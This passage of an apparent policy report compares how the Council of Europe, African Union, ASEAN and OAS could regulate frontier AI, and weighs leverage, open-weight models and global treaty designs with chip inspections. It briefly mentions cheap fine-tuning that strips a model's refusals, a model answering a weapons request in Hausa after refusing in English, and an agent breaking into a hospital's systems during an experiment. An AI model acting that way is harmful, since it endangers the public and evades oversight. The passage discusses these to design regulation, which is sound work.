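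The Council of Europe has a permanent secretariat, including a Treaty Office that tracks signatures, ratifications and declarations. It has long made treaties, so the drafters could reuse earlier solutions such as the Budapest Convention's rule on five ratifications. All 46 member states have accepted the European Convention on Human Rights. The drafters could refer to the rights in it, which a court already interprets, instead of negotiating new ones. The members are also willing to pay for bodies such as GRECO that monitor them.

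The Council of Europe's experience of making treaties and its members' shared human rights law probably helped the drafters most. The court matters more once a treaty exists, and it has no authority over the eleven non-member states that took part in the talks. Meeting all five conditions does not guarantee strong rules on frontier models. The Council of Europe met them all, but its treaty has no threshold for frontier models and no duty to report incidents.

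| Condition | African Union | ASEAN | OAS |
|---|---|---|---|
| Permanent secretariat | Yes, in Addis Ababa | Yes, in Jakarta | Yes, in Washington |
| Habit of binding treaties | Yes, but states often ratify slowly | Mainly on trade and security | Yes, including on human rights and corruption |
| Shared human rights law | The African Charter, which binds nearly every member | A declaration from 2012, which does not bind | The American Convention, without the United States and Canada |
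| Human rights court | Yes, for states that accept it | No | Yes, for states that accept it |
| Money for monitoring | Depends heavily on foreign donors | A small budget, with equal contributions from rich and poor members | Depends heavily on the United States |

### The African Union

The main African text on AI is the African Union's *Continental Artificial Intelligence Strategy* (2024), which ministers adopted in Accra that July for the AU's 55 member states. It recommends action in fifteen areas, from data and skills to ethics and safety, but does not require governments to act. *The Global Majority in International AI Governance* (Okolo and Raji, 2026) describes it as non-binding guidance that lays the foundation for a binding regional instrument. In April 2025, at a summit in Rwanda, 49 of the 55 governments endorsed an Africa Declaration on Artificial Intelligence, which is not a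 treaty either.

The strategy makes one proposal that is bolder than anything in the Convention, an independent regional ethics board that would review applications from research groups that want to develop "novel, large-scale AI systems" with a potentially significant effect on African societies. This review would come before development, when the Convention mostly does not apply. But the strategy does not define "large-scale", require anyone to apply or give the board a clear power to refuse. The board might also have little to review, since the strategy names the lack of powerful computers as one of the main barriers to AI in Africa.

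The safety section of the African Union's strategy deals mainly with intruders, data breaches, disinformation and attacks on infrastructure. It recommends a centre of excellence to analyse these risks and an annual conference on AI safety and security. Elsewhere in the strategy, the African Union suggests that each country keep a public register of the AI systems in use there and any incidents they cause. These registers could develop into the incident reporting that the Convention lacks, although they would cover systems only once they are in use, not during training.

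The AU does make binding treaties, and the Malabo Convention on cyber security and personal data suggests how long one on AI might take. Officials drafted it in 2011, and the AU adopted it on 27 June 2014. It needed 15 ratifications to take effect. According to EU Cyber Direct's *Africa's cybersecurity treaty enters into force*, it did so on 8 June 2023, 30 days after Mauritania deposited the fifteenth. If officials began drafting an AI treaty in 2027 and it took as long, it would take effect in 2039.

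A lower threshold would have solved only part of the problem. Ghana deposited the fifth ratification of the Malabo Convention in June 2019 (African Union, 2024). With the Council of Europe's threshold of five, the convention could have taken effect about four years earlier, but still five years after its adoption.

Ratification also depended on persistent individuals. Two African officials told the Carnegie Endowment (2023) that getting the treaty from adoption to ratification had been difficult. One of them, Moctar Yedaly, had coordinated work on the treaty at the AU Commission. He later became Mauritania's minister for digital transformation and pushed for its ratification, the last one needed.

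By July 2024 the treaty had 16 ratifications. Nigeria and South Africa had signed but not ratified it, and Egypt, Ethiopia, Kenya and Morocco had done neither. Chatham House's *The AU took important action on cybersecurity at its 2024 summit* (2024) argues that the small number of ratifications limits the treaty's credibility across the continent. An African treaty on frontier models would have the same weakness if the largest markets stayed out, because a developer could ignore it with little consequence.

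The Malabo Convention can restrict how companies handle Africans' personal data, but it has no rules on testing or releasing AI models. At the national level, Kenya and Nigeria are drafting some of the most demanding duties for AI providers that Schwab and colleagues found in their sample.

### ASEAN

ASEAN's eleven members decide by consensus, and their charter commits them not to interfere in one another's internal affairs. Both principles would make it hard for ASEAN to copy the Council of Europe's stronger monitoring bodies. If a team of foreign experts questioned Vietnamese officials about a developer's tests and published its criticism, Vietnam could object to this as interference.

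Most of ASEAN's texts on AI are voluntary. Its 2024 guide on AI governance and ethics gives companies and governments seven principles, with case studies and templates for assessing risk. Okolo and Raji explain that the guide sorts AI systems into three risk levels, and that people must keep control of the highest-risk systems at all times. In January 2025 ASEAN's digital ministers approved an expanded guide on generative AI and a roadmap for responsible AI (Kao, *Remarks for Opening Ceremony of ASEAN AI Malaysia Summit 2025*, 2025). The expanded guide comes closest to covering frontier models, but developers do not have to follow it.

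ASEAN's leaders adopted a declaration on a shared AI safety network on 26 October 2025. Digital Policy Alert's *ASEAN Member States adopted Declaration on Establishment of ASEAN AI Safety Network* describes the network as voluntary. CADE's *ASEAN launches AI Safety Network to coordinate regional standards and risk management* reports that the leaders left ministers to decide how it would work and who would pay for it. In January 2026, Malaysia's digital minister announced that the secretariat would be in Kuala Lumpur (The Star, *Asean AI safety network secretariat to be based in KL*, 2026). The network had still not been formally established that July, when ASEAN's Secretary-General, Kao (2026), promised in *Remarks at the High-Level Meeting on Global AI Governance* that it would be within the year.

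A voluntary network could help Singapore share test methods with neighbours that cannot afford their own evaluators, but it cannot make a developer hand over a model for testing.

ASEAN can produce binding rules when its members expect to profit from them. On 14 November 2026 they signed the Digital Economy Framework Agreement, after talks that began in September 2023. *ASEAN states sign Digital Economy Framework Agreement* (Cepeda, 2026) describes it as ASEAN's first standalone binding agreement on the digital economy, covering AI as well as payments, data flows and cybersecurity. Singapore's trade ministry expects it to take effect in mid-May 2027, 180 days after signing.

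ASEAN's Digital Economy Framework Agreement (DEFA) probably contains little on frontier models. 蕃新聞's *東協11國簽署數位經濟框架協定DEFA，條文尚未公布* (2026) found no published text as of 15 November, so outsiders could not yet check what the agreement requires. But ASEAN's *Framework for Negotiating DEFA* (2023) had placed AI under "Cooperation on Emerging Topics", which aimed to have regulators work together as technology changes. In July 2026 Kao also described the AI part of the agreement as cooperation. The agreement therefore seems more likely to require regulators to consult each other than to require testing of AI models.

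The agreement's most useful feature for AI safety may be that members that are ready can start a project and the others can join later. Singapore's deputy prime minister, Gan Kim Yong, told Cepeda that ASEAN would therefore not have to move at the speed of its slowest member. If ASEAN later added AI safety terms to the agreement, Singapore and Malaysia could begin exchanging incident reports without waiting for Laos or Myanmar.

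Letting countries ratify a treaty at different times works badly when the country that causes the danger is among the last to do so. ASEAN's agreement on smoke from forest fires took effect in 2003, but Indonesia, where many of the worst fires burn, did not ratify it until 2014.

### Latin America and the OAS

Of the three organisations, the OAS has the legal structure most like the Council of Europe's. The American Convention on Human Rights binds most Latin American countries, and the Inter-American Court of Human Rights in San José can rule against states that accept its jurisdiction. Funding would be a greater difficulty, because the United States has long paid about half of the OAS's regular budget. An OAS body that monitored frontier developers would therefore depend on money from the government least likely to want such a body.

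The region's best-known common text on AI is the Santiago Declaration, which came from a ministerial summit hosted by Chile in October 2023. It takes a human rights approach and adopts the ten principles of UNESCO's recommendation on AI ethics. According to Okolo and Raji, it recognises the need to reduce risks but does not sort them into categories, so it has no special rules for the most capable models. The summit also led to a working group and a proposal for an intergovernmental council on AI. Ministers met again in Montevideo in October 2024 to strengthen cooperation, but none of this work binds the participating governments.

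The Inter-American Court could clarify some duties without a new treaty. Any OAS member state can ask it for an advisory opinion on the American Convention, even if nobody has suffered harm yet. Colombia requested one about the environment, and the Court held in 2017 that a state can be responsible when activities under its control harm people in another country.

A Latin American government could ask the Inter-American Court of Human Rights a similar question about frontier AI, such as whether the right to life requires states to have dangerous models tested. The answer would not bind states in the way a judgment does, and the United States has not accepted the Court's jurisdiction. But it could still influence national courts and lawmakers before a disaster happened. The European Court of Human Rights has much narrower powers to give advisory opinions, so Latin America is better equipped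 than Europe in this respect.

Latin America also has the easiest route into the Convention, because Argentina, Costa Rica, Mexico, Peru and Uruguay helped negotiate it and can join without an invitation. Only Uruguay has signed, and it has not ratified. Brazil and Chile would have to accede, although Schwab and colleagues find that both are legislating on AI ahead of several G7 countries.

### Joining the Convention or writing another treaty

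Many governments have good reason to hesitate before joining a treaty that others wrote. Schwab and colleagues point out that no state from Africa, South Asia, Southeast Asia or the East Asian mainland negotiated the Convention. Cameroon and Ghana became observers on the drafting committee in 2025, after it had finished the text. GPPi says the narrow range of like-minded governments raises questions about the treaty's legitimacy. Okolo and Raji argue that real participation means helping to create an agreement from the start, and that an invitation to sign the finished text is not enough.

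The treaty might well have looked different if more countries had helped negotiate it. The AU's strategy gives much more weight than the treaty does to environmental damage, access to AI and the loss of African languages and knowledge. Wider participation would also help with frontier safety. A model might refuse a request for help with a weapon in English but answer it in Hausa, and a testing team with no Hausa speakers could miss this.

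Supporters of the Convention can reply that it is open to accession, and non-European countries have joined earlier Council of Europe treaties. Okolo and Raji count eight that have joined the organisation's data protection convention, five of them African: Cabo Verde, Mauritius, Morocco, Senegal and Tunisia. Morocco and Tunisia had joined that convention but had not ratified the AU's own Malabo Convention by July 2024.

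Accession is only a partial answer, because a country that joins this way needs the consent of every Party and has to accept the existing text. But it gets a seat in the Conference of the Parties and could help write a later protocol. African and Asian countries that joined early could therefore influence the rules that matter most for frontier models, even though they had no part in writing the general principles.

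A separate treaty would give a region more control. African governments, for instance, could include the ethics board and give their own court a role, and no European Party could keep them out. But they would have to negotiate and ratify a whole new treaty. If they copied the Convention too closely, they would also copy its exemption for unreleased models and its option of voluntary measures for companies. If each region set its own threshold for frontier models, the same model could need testing under one treaty but not another.

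Joining the treaty is quicker for a country the Parties will accept, but it would not bring in a whole region at once. The accession procedure is for individual states, so the AU and ASEAN could not join on behalf of their members as the EU did. Some ASEAN governments would probably not get every Party's consent to join a treaty on human rights and democracy.

For frontier models, the five Latin American negotiators would gain more from ratifying the Convention and pressing for a protocol than from starting again through the OAS. ASEAN has better prospects with an addition to its digital agreement, because its members have already accepted that some can go first. African countries that want to act soon could apply to join the Convention once it is in force, while the AU works on a regional treaty that goes further. They could join both, as Senegal and Mauritius have done with the African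 and European treaties on data protection.

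## Whether one region's rules can bind developers based elsewhere

A government that joins a treaty on frontier models still has to deal with companies based mainly in the United States and China. Council of Europe members have no authority over a laboratory in California, but a foreign developer may accept their safety rules to keep access to their customers, public budgets, courts, data centre sites and a few essential factories.

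### Where the models and the computing power are

Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI*, which draws on customs records, estimated in October 2026 that 72 percent of AI computing power since 2022 has ended up in the United States and about 10 percent in China, including chips that China makes itself. That leaves about 18 percent for everyone else. *Compute Forecast*, from the scenario project Europe 2031, assumes a share of roughly 5 percent for Europe, down from 6 or 7 percent in early 2025. It counts the United Kingdom and Norway as part of Europe, so its figure is a reasonable stand-in for the Council of Europe's members. But the figure is an assumption based on electrical capacity, and the two estimates are not strictly comparable.

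Even these figures may overstate European control, because a data centre in Europe can belong to a foreign company. Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle owned about 71 percent of the world's AI computing power at the end of 2025, according to Epoch AI.

The models are similarly concentrated. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) counts 50 notable models from the United States in 2025, 30 from China and one each from the United Kingdom and France. It uses a hand-picked list and assigns a model to a country if at least one of the model's authors works at an institution based there.

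Google DeepMind has its head office in the United Kingdom, but the country's plans for computing power have run into trouble. *UK's biggest AI supercomputer may have to wait until 2030s* (Euronews, 2026) reports that the country's largest planned AI supercomputer may not get enough electricity this decade. Nscale is the company behind it, according to *Nvidia-backed Neocloud Nscale faces years of delay* (Cawley, 2026).

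France has Mistral AI, and investors at a 2026 summit pledged more than €110 billion for data centres there that would add about 10 gigawatts of capacity (Chang, 2026, *France attracted over EUR110 billion in AI and data center pledges*), though the grid and slow permits could delay them. An older project, a €50 billion campus in the village of Fouju, is backed by an Emirati fund, France's state investment bank, Mistral and Nvidia (Terra Daily, *France's data centre ambitions bump up against rural fears*).

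Mistral's existing purchases are smaller. It borrowed $830 million to buy 13,800 Nvidia chips for its own data centre (Laurent, 2026, *Mistral réunit 722 millions d'euros pour financer l'achat de 13 800 GPU*). If each chip performs about 10<sup>15</sup> useful operations a second, they would reach California's threshold of 10<sup>26</sup> operations in about 84 days. Mistral could therefore train what California law defines as a frontier model on its own machines. But according to a 2025 list by Epoch AI, xAI planned about forty times as many chips, roughly 550,000, for a single site in Memphis.

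### What a region can use as leverage

A region can bind foreign developers most powerfully through market access, by making safety duties a condition of selling there, as the EU does. *What Does AI Success Look Like?* (2026) notes that the AI Act also applies to companies outside the EU if their systems' results affect people inside it. Foreign developers must normally appoint an EU representative before selling a general-purpose model there, which gives the authorities somebody to contact.

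A developer can respond to a region's rule by staying away, selling a restricted version there or following the rule everywhere. It would accept a testing duty that cost €100 million a year for a market that earned it €1 billion, but probably not for one that earned it €50 million. The EU has about 450 million people, while the United Kingdom, Switzerland and Norway together have about 84 million. Those three countries would find it much harder to impose an expensive duty on their own, and would do better to use the same tests as the EU. A region's threat to exclude a model also becomes less credible as the model becomes more useful, because local hospitals and businesses would lose it too.

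Public procurement avoids the question of jurisdiction because the developer agrees to the contract. A health ministry could require the results of dangerous-capability tests, notice of serious incidents, and the right to end the contract if either was missing. The terms could also cover how the company trained the model. But the developer can decline to bid, leave the sale to a reseller that has no access to the test results, or offer a special government edition and change nothing for other customers. Procurement terms are most effective when many public bodies use the same clauses, since a developer that might turn down one Norwegian ministry would hesitate to lose every public customer in Europe.

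Liability makes developers pay for harm after it happens, in the hope that they will take more care beforehand. The EU proposed a directive on AI liability in 2022 and scrapped it in 2025, according to *Catastrophic Liability* (2025). The EU's new product liability law partly fills the gap. It treats software as a product, lets courts order companies to disclose evidence, and lets injured people claim from an importer or representative if the manufacturer is outside the EU. Member states have until 9 December 2026 to bring it into national law.

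A developer can't escape this kind of claim with a clause in its terms of service, but it can keep few assets in Europe and make the claimant pursue it in American courts. It could also insure itself or withdraw the product. Liability works badly for catastrophes because the damage could exceed everything the developer owns.

Control over **local data centres** is more direct. An authority can inspect a building, require its operator to report large training runs and, in an extreme case, cut off the power. It can also attach conditions to planning permission or a grid connection. Mistral already argues that France's cheap nuclear power should go to European firms rather than American ones (Stan, 2026, *France's energy advantage is its AI edge, if it keeps it*).

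Developers can easily train their models outside Europe, where about 95 percent of the world's AI computing power is located. They could also serve European customers from abroad, though with some delay in each answer. Local data centres may be more useful for protecting Europe than for putting pressure on developers. Europe 2031 argues that foreign companies and governments would hesitate to cut off a continent that owned a meaningful share of the world's computing power.

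A region could affect developers elsewhere most dramatically by restricting the supply of key equipment. The Dutch company ASML is the only maker of the extreme ultraviolet machines that print the finest patterns on advanced chips. TSMC in Taiwan uses them to make almost every leading AI chip. A halt to Dutch exports of these machines would eventually slow frontier developers everywhere.

A ban on exporting ASML's chipmaking machines would slow careful AI developers as much as careless ones. It would take some time to slow any of them, since chip factories could keep using the machines they have for as long as they could maintain them. The machines contain American components, so the US government could retaliate against ASML itself. Leicht, in *How AI Safety Is Getting Middle Powers Wrong*, accepts that countries in the chip supply chain have real leverage but calls using it "economically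 suicidal". An export ban makes sense only as a last resort, and it would be a poor way to enforce a duty to report incidents.

### Models that reached Europe late or not at all

Companies withhold some models from Europe, though usually for reasons other than AI safety law. Euronews' *Data protection rules slow LLM rollout in Europe, study says* (2026) describes a study which found that developers had delayed or blocked 11 percent of advanced language model releases in Europe compared with the United States, and which attributed this to data protection rules.

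When Meta released Llama 4 in April 2025, it withheld the licence to use the multimodal models, which work with images as well as text, from people living in the EU and companies based there. Anyone elsewhere could download them. Meta had earlier blamed unpredictable European regulation for withholding a similar model, during a dispute over training on Europeans' personal data.

Such caution can affect countries outside the EU. OpenAI launched its video generator Sora in the United States in December 2024 but did not offer it in the EU, the United Kingdom or Switzerland until the end of February 2025. A Council of Europe member outside the EU can therefore face the same delay as EU countries without having any of their legal powers over the developer.

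In 2026 Europeans went without access to some AI models for reasons that had little to do with their own rules. Digital Journal's *OpenAI restricts limited release of new model to US only* (2026) reports that in June OpenAI limited the first release of a new model to the United States. Anthropic had shut off all access to some of its models because it could not reliably comply with a restriction on foreign nationals. Euronews' *The EU got access to Anthropic's most powerful model, months later* (2026) reports that ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency, got access to Anthropic's Mythos 5, a model with powerful hacking abilities, three months after selected partners did.

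None of these cases shows a developer withholding a frontier model to avoid the AI Act's safety duties. That is mildly encouraging for regulators, but the Commission has only been able to enforce those duties for a few months. The events of June are more worrying for anyone who relies on market access to influence developers, because threatening to close the European market has no effect on a company that is already keeping its model in its home country.

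### Do European safety rules spread abroad?

The legal scholar Anu Bradford coined the term "Brussels Effect" for the way companies adopt EU rules even in countries that do not require them. *Reclaiming Constitutional Authority of Algorithmic Power* (2025) explains that companies do this because compliance is costly and they fear losing the EU market. Bradford's theory requires a large market, a capable regulator, strict rules and a target that cannot move away, such as consumers. It also requires a product or process that the company cannot easily divide between markets. The dispute over AI is mostly about this last condition.

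Schwab and colleagues summarise both sides. Christoph (2026) argues that companies can limit AI compliance to one region in a way they could not with data protection. To comply with the EU's data protection law, companies rebuilt their storage and consent systems, and then had no economic reason to keep a weaker system elsewhere. With AI, a company can sell the same model everywhere, give European customers full documentation and give others only what local law requires. Keeping two levels of documentation adds little cost, because the expensive part, building the model, is already done.

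Iradukunda (2025) replies, in effect, that the EU's Code of Practice is different because its safety measures apply to the model rather than to the products built on it. Making a separate model for each market would cost too much, so companies that have signed the Code would follow it worldwide.

The two positions are closer than they look. Christoph makes an exception for frontier models, where reducing a risk may eventually require changes to the model itself, but only if the EU specifies its requirements early enough to shape development. The answer probably differs from one safety measure to the next:

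| Safety measure | Could a developer confine it to Europe? |
|---|---|
| Leaving dangerous biology texts out of the training data | Only by training a second model |
| Protecting the model's weights from theft | Hardly, because a thief needs only one copy from anywhere |
| Testing for dangerous capabilities | It tests the shared model once, but can keep the results from other governments |
| Training the model to refuse dangerous requests | Yes, by adjusting a separate version |
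| Filtering questions and answers | Yes, by the customer's location |
| Reporting incidents to an authority | Yes |

Iradukunda's argument is most convincing for the first three measures, and Christoph is right about reporting. Refusals and filters are the difficult cases. If a developer spends $1 billion on training and could adjust a European version for $10 million, the fact that the model is trained once does not rule out a separate version, which would add only 1 percent to the cost. But the company would then have to test and maintain both versions and explain to customers elsewhere why theirs was less safe.

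Filters that vary by country already have a precedent. In January 2026, after an outcry over sexualised images of real people, X announced that it would block its chatbot Grok from producing certain such images in places where they were illegal. X could do this without changing the underlying model. A regional rule against help with hacking could, in principle, also lead developers to filter by country, and an attacker in Europe could then evade the filter by pretending to be somewhere else.

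Relying on market pressure to spread rules has other limits. It reaches companies that have refused the Code, such as Meta, only through the Act's more general duties. It also gives other countries a safer model without the information behind it. *Catastrophic Liability* points out that the Act opens a developer's documentation only to the EU's own authorities, so Switzerland might benefit from a test in Brussels but have no right to see the results. A treaty could add that right. Finally, a developer that changed its practice only to keep European customers could change it back if the EU relaxed the law.

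### Leicht's case against regulating development

Leicht, whose doubts about treaties came up earlier, thinks countries without frontier developers should stop trying to control how others build models. He wrote his main argument in January 2026, before the Commission could enforce the rules on models. He accepts that a rule for a vital market can change development abroad, but thinks this influence causes the political trouble. If, to sell in Paris, a company has to alter its model for everyone, he argues, Americans will see the rule as European control over an American industry.

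Leicht thinks such rules worked best when few politicians were paying attention. Officials could quietly negotiate the details of a data protection law, and companies had built their systems around it before serious opposition formed. AI is now too prominent for that. If a European duty became a real burden, a developer could ask the US administration to threaten retaliation. Leicht concedes that his criticism of the AI Act applies least to its rules on general-purpose models, and that the Code's safety chapter is an effective tool. But he doubts that the extra transparency beyond what California's law already provides was worth the effort.

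Leicht also thinks the attempt does harm. In the United States, opponents can dismiss safety proposals as European imports. In the countries that try it, safety advocates ask governments to use scarce influence for the whole world's benefit, and governments then stop listening to them about national concerns. He would rather these advocates worked on defences against AI misuse, the economic damage if income moves to American AI companies, and the risk that rapid change leads to war.

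More recently, according to Reed, Leicht has proposed a far more expensive plan, in which a group of allied democracies would build their own frontier models for about $500 billion over four years. That is $125 billion a year, almost exactly what investors pledged to France at the 2026 summit. If the plan worked, these countries would regulate developers on their own territory, and much of the present problem would disappear. But it would also add another competitor at the frontier, and the funding would have to continue for all four years.

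One reply is that Leicht gives up leverage too easily. *How can the middle powers avoid getting trounced* argues that countries in the chip supply chain should make their support for the United States depend on access to its frontier models, and be willing to turn to China if they do not get it. But this strategy aims to obtain models, while a safety regulator may need to keep one out. A government could ask for both access and test results, but it would have to decide which to give up if Washington offered only one.

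Schwab and colleagues reply more modestly that countries can close gaps in their own laws before they agree internationally on which capabilities to prohibit. They also cite Hodes (2026), who expects voluntary commitments to gradually become shared tests and market expectations that work much like regulation. A treaty body that published good test methods could help this happen even if no American developer were bound to use them.

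The best answer to Leicht may be that his own priorities are a reason to support rules on development alongside preparations for deployment. To defend its hospitals against AI-assisted hacking, a country needs to know what the newest models can do before criminals get hold of them. ENISA's three-month wait for Mythos 5 was a problem of deployment and resilience, and a right to test the model before its release would have helped solve it.

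Leicht is right about the politics of expensive demands, especially from small states. His argument is weaker for duties that cost little, such as reporting incidents and giving evaluators access, because a developer has less reason to start a trade dispute over them. Events since January partly support his critics, because the model rules took effect on time and the Commission is questioning two American companies. The first large fine would be a much better test of his prediction about American retaliation.

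Timing is also a problem for both sides. On the podcast High Variance, Leicht and his host discuss why countries without a frontier laboratory may have only a few years to act. A protocol on frontier models that took effect in the mid-2030s would come too late.

### Models that anyone can download

Most of these levers depend on the developer keeping control of its model. Some developers instead publish the weights, so anyone can download the model, run it on their own computers and change it. According to Stanford HAI, developers offered 45 of the 95 notable models of 2025 through an online interface, and the next largest group had unrestricted open weights.

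A market ban achieves little when a model's weights are public. In January 2025 Italy's data protection authority ordered the Chinese company DeepSeek to stop processing Italian users' data, after the company told the authority that it did not operate in Italy and that European law did not apply to it. DeepSeek's app disappeared from Italian app stores, but Italians could still download the weights and run the model without sending any data to China.

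An order to withdraw a published model would have the same weakness. It could stop the developer and the large hosting platforms from distributing the model, but it could not delete the copies people already had. A licence can forbid use in Europe, as Meta's did, but somebody planning an attack will ignore it. The developer's filters don't help either, because users can run the model without them.

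Removing a model's trained refusals also takes little computing power, and European law mostly doesn't cover it. Under the Commission's guidelines, someone who modifies a model normally becomes its legal provider only if the change takes more than a third of the computing power used for the original training. For a model of 200 billion parameters whose training took 2.4 × 10<sup>25</sup> operations, the limit would be 8 × 10<sup>24</sup>. Removing its refusals by retraining it on 100 million tokens would take about 1.2 × 10<sup>20</sup> operations, or about 1/67,000 of the limit.

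The time to regulate is therefore before a developer publishes a model's weights. The developer should test a version with the safeguards removed, since others will soon remove them. If that version gives real help with a biological weapon, the company should not publish the weights. A European authority can enforce such a rule against Mistral or against a foreign company that sells other products in Europe, but it has almost no means of enforcing it against a company with no European business.

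One example is Meta, which has a large European business. When it announced its Muse Wonder model in October 2026, it had not said whether it would publish the weights. Constantin (2026) writes in *Meta says its new Muse model has reached the AI frontier* that this decision determines how the company files in Europe. But a frontier model would keep the AI Act's strictest duties either way, because the Act's exemption of open models from some paperwork does not cover models with systemic risk.

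After a model is published, a region can still regulate those who use it within its borders. It can require cloud companies to check who rents large numbers of chips, and hold businesses responsible for what they build. These measures would catch a careless bank or hospital more reliably than a small group working on its own computers.

### Models that stay inside a foreign laboratory

A developer can also avoid the market by not selling the model. It might use its best model in California to write code, run experiments and help design the next model, and offer Europeans only an older one. European buyers would then have no contract for the newer model, and no importer would bring it into Europe.

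The law may reach further than this suggests. Andrš (2026), in *You Don't Have to Sell It to Be Bound by It*, warns companies not to assume that a model kept in-house falls outside the AI Act. Recital 97 of the Act gives some support to this warning. It says that the duties should not apply to a company's own model used for purely internal processes, if these are not essential for providing a product or service to others and do not affect people's rights. A model that runs part of a service sold in Europe might not qualify for this exception, even if no customer used it directly. It is much harder to argue that a model is essential to a current product when it only helps with research on its successor.

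Even if the Act applied, the Commission would first have to learn that the model existed. It could then use its powers against a company that sells other models in the EU, but it could not send inspectors into a building in California without permission. A company with no sales or assets in Europe could ignore the Commission.

This matters because an unreleased model can still cause harm abroad. Thieves could steal the weights, or an agent could break into a Norwegian hospital's computers during an internal experiment. Norway could open a criminal investigation, and the patients could sue for damages. But Norway would need the help of American authorities to stop the company from repeating the experiment.

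## What global rules could do that a regional treaty cannot

A global agreement on frontier AI could do three things that a regional treaty can't, provided the United States and China joined. It could stop developers from moving dangerous work to countries without rules, ease the race between rivals who each fear falling behind, and let inspectors check training runs on site in data centers. It would not need every country, because the United States and China have more than four fifths of the computing power and most other countries have too little to train a frontier model.

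### Moving the work elsewhere

If Norway made developers test their models before using them internally, a company in Oslo could move its research to Texas, where it could also rent far more chips. Norway would lose the jobs and the world would face the same risk. A credible threat to leave can also persuade a government to soften its law.

A treaty that covered the United States and China would remove most of the places a developer could move to avoid its rules. Some would remain, such as the Gulf states, which are building large data centres, but they depend on imported chips that the treaty's members could refuse to sell them. The Montreal Protocol of 1987, which protects the ozone layer, worked partly through trade restrictions of this kind. It banned its parties from trading in ozone-destroying chemicals with countries outside the treaty, which made staying out expensive, and every UN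 member has since joined.

### Two rivals and a cautious region

In a hypothetical rivalry between two states, A and B, each state can race to build the most capable models or hold back until it has tested its models properly. The numbers show how good each outcome is for each state, and higher is better.

| | B holds back | B races |
|---|---|---|
| A holds back | A gets 3, B gets 3 | A gets 0, B gets 4 |
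| A races | A gets 4, B gets 0 | A gets 1, B gets 1 |

If B holds back, A gets 4 by racing and 3 by holding back. If B races, A gets 1 by racing and 0 by holding back. A is therefore 1 point better off racing whatever B does, and the same is true for B. Both race and get 1 each, although they would have got 3 each if both had held back. Game theorists call this a prisoner's dilemma.

Now a third region, too small to win the race, adopts strict rules for its own developers. This makes the world slightly safer, which is worth, say, 0.2 points to A and to B whatever they do, so every number in the table rises by 0.2. If B holds back, A gets 4.2 by racing and 3.2 by holding back. If B races, A gets 1.2 by racing and 0.2 by holding back. The gain from racing is still 1 point in both cases. The region's rules may be good for its own people, but they give neither rival a reason to slow down.

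A would choose differently if racing carried a large enough penalty. Suppose a treaty includes inspections, the others catch A cheating with probability p, and A then loses c points, for instance through sanctions. Holding back is better for A if p × c is greater than 1. If inspectors catch 95 percent of cheats, a penalty of just over 1 point is enough. If they catch only 10 percent, the penalty has to exceed 10 points. The region could impose such a penalty on its own by closing its market to any state that raced, but this would work only if A valued that market more than the advantage from racing.

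The result also depends on how dangerous the rivals think the race is. A's leaders might believe that racing ahead alone could easily end in an accident that hurt A too, making that outcome worth only 2 points instead of 4. A would then prefer to hold back if B did. If A thinks B will hold back with probability q, it expects 3q points from holding back and 2q + (1 − q) from racing, so it should hold back if q is above one half. A would need good evidence of what B was doing more than a threat of punishment. Shared science about the risks could lead rivals to see the race this way, and inspections could then raise q.

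Real rivals also deal with each other repeatedly, which normally makes cooperation easier because each can punish the other later. That helps much less if one side expects a lead to be permanent. *Breaking the deadlock on AI governance*, a Chatham House paper by Wilkinson, Krasodomski and colleagues (2026), describes the main prize in the contest between the US and China as a superintelligence that would give the winner an advantage its rivals could not match.

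### Inspecting the chips

A Council of Europe monitor could inspect a data centre in Norway with Norway's permission, but it could not check a training run in Texas or Inner Mongolia.

Large training runs are hard to hide completely. A run at California's threshold would take 90 days on about 13,000 chips, nearly as many as Mistral bought. At roughly 2 kilowatts per chip, including cooling, they would draw about 26 megawatts. Only a few companies make such chips, so governments could trace them from the factory. But counting chips doesn't show whether they are being used to train a new model or to answer customers' questions.

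In 2023 the computer scientist Yonadav Shavit proposed a way for inspectors to check what AI chips had been used to train. Each chip would occasionally save a digital fingerprint of the model weights it was working on, and the developer would keep records of its training runs. Inspectors would pick chips at random and compare their fingerprints with the records, repeating small parts of the training to confirm the records were genuine.

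The inspectors could check a random sample of chips instead of every one. If a company with 10,000 chips secretly used 500 of them for a banned run, a random check of 60 chips would find at least one of the 500 with a probability of 1 − 0.95<sup>60</sup>, or about 95 percent. This works only if the inspectors know about all 10,000 chips and the company cannot fake the fingerprints.

The two countries that matter most, China and the United States, have different reasons to refuse global rules. Wilkinson and colleagues judge that China cannot accept rules that give outsiders access to confidential model weights and training processes. They also think the United States has no incentive to restrain its industry by treaty when it can regulate at home. Shavit's design would let developers keep their weights on their own premises, which should make China's objection easier to answer. But each country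 would still have to trust measuring equipment inside the other's buildings.

### Three designs for a global treaty

In 2025 Scholefield, Martin and Barten proposed a conditional treaty. Developers could keep training models above a compute threshold, but auditors would examine the models and each developer's security and management. A network of national AI safety institutes would oversee the audits and could pause development if the risks became unacceptable. A Council of Europe protocol could copy most of this proposal for its own members, but the power to pause would matter most in the United States and China.

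Two years earlier, Robert Trager and colleagues had proposed certifying countries instead of companies. An international body would check whether each country's regulation met agreed minimum standards, much as the International Civil Aviation Organization does for air safety. Members would refuse to import products that relied on AI from an uncertified country, and could also refuse to sell chips to that country. This would give outsiders a strong reason to join. National regulators would do the detailed work, so international inspectors would see few company secrets. But customs officers would struggle to find out which AI had helped to design a car, and few governments would dare to turn away American or Chinese goods.

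The Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a Californian non-profit that wants to prevent superintelligence, published a much stricter draft treaty in November 2025. It would ban training runs above 10<sup>24</sup> operations and monitor those above 10<sup>22</sup>. Anyone with computing power equal to more than 16 of Nvidia's H100 chips would have to keep it at a registered site open to monitoring. Members would deny chips to countries outside the treaty and could impose sanctions or, as a last resort, act directly to disable a dangerous project.

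The ban in this draft starts at a hundredth of California's threshold, so it would stop companies from training new frontier models by today's methods. It would also be much harder to police than a ban at California's threshold, because inspectors would have to search many more buildings. A 90-day run of 10<sup>24</sup> operations needs only about 130 chips, which fit into two of Nvidia's large racks.

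A more modest proposal, from an article in Just Security, covers only incidents. It calls for the existing AI safety institutes and China to form a rapid response network, with binding commitments to exchange incident data within 24 to 48 hours. The article argues that the world cannot wait for a decade of ratifications, which it says the International Atomic Energy Agency required. In fact, the agency's statute took effect nine months after governments approved it in October 1956. Compulsory inspections did take longer, because the treaty that requires most countries without nuclear weapons to accept them took effect only in 1970.

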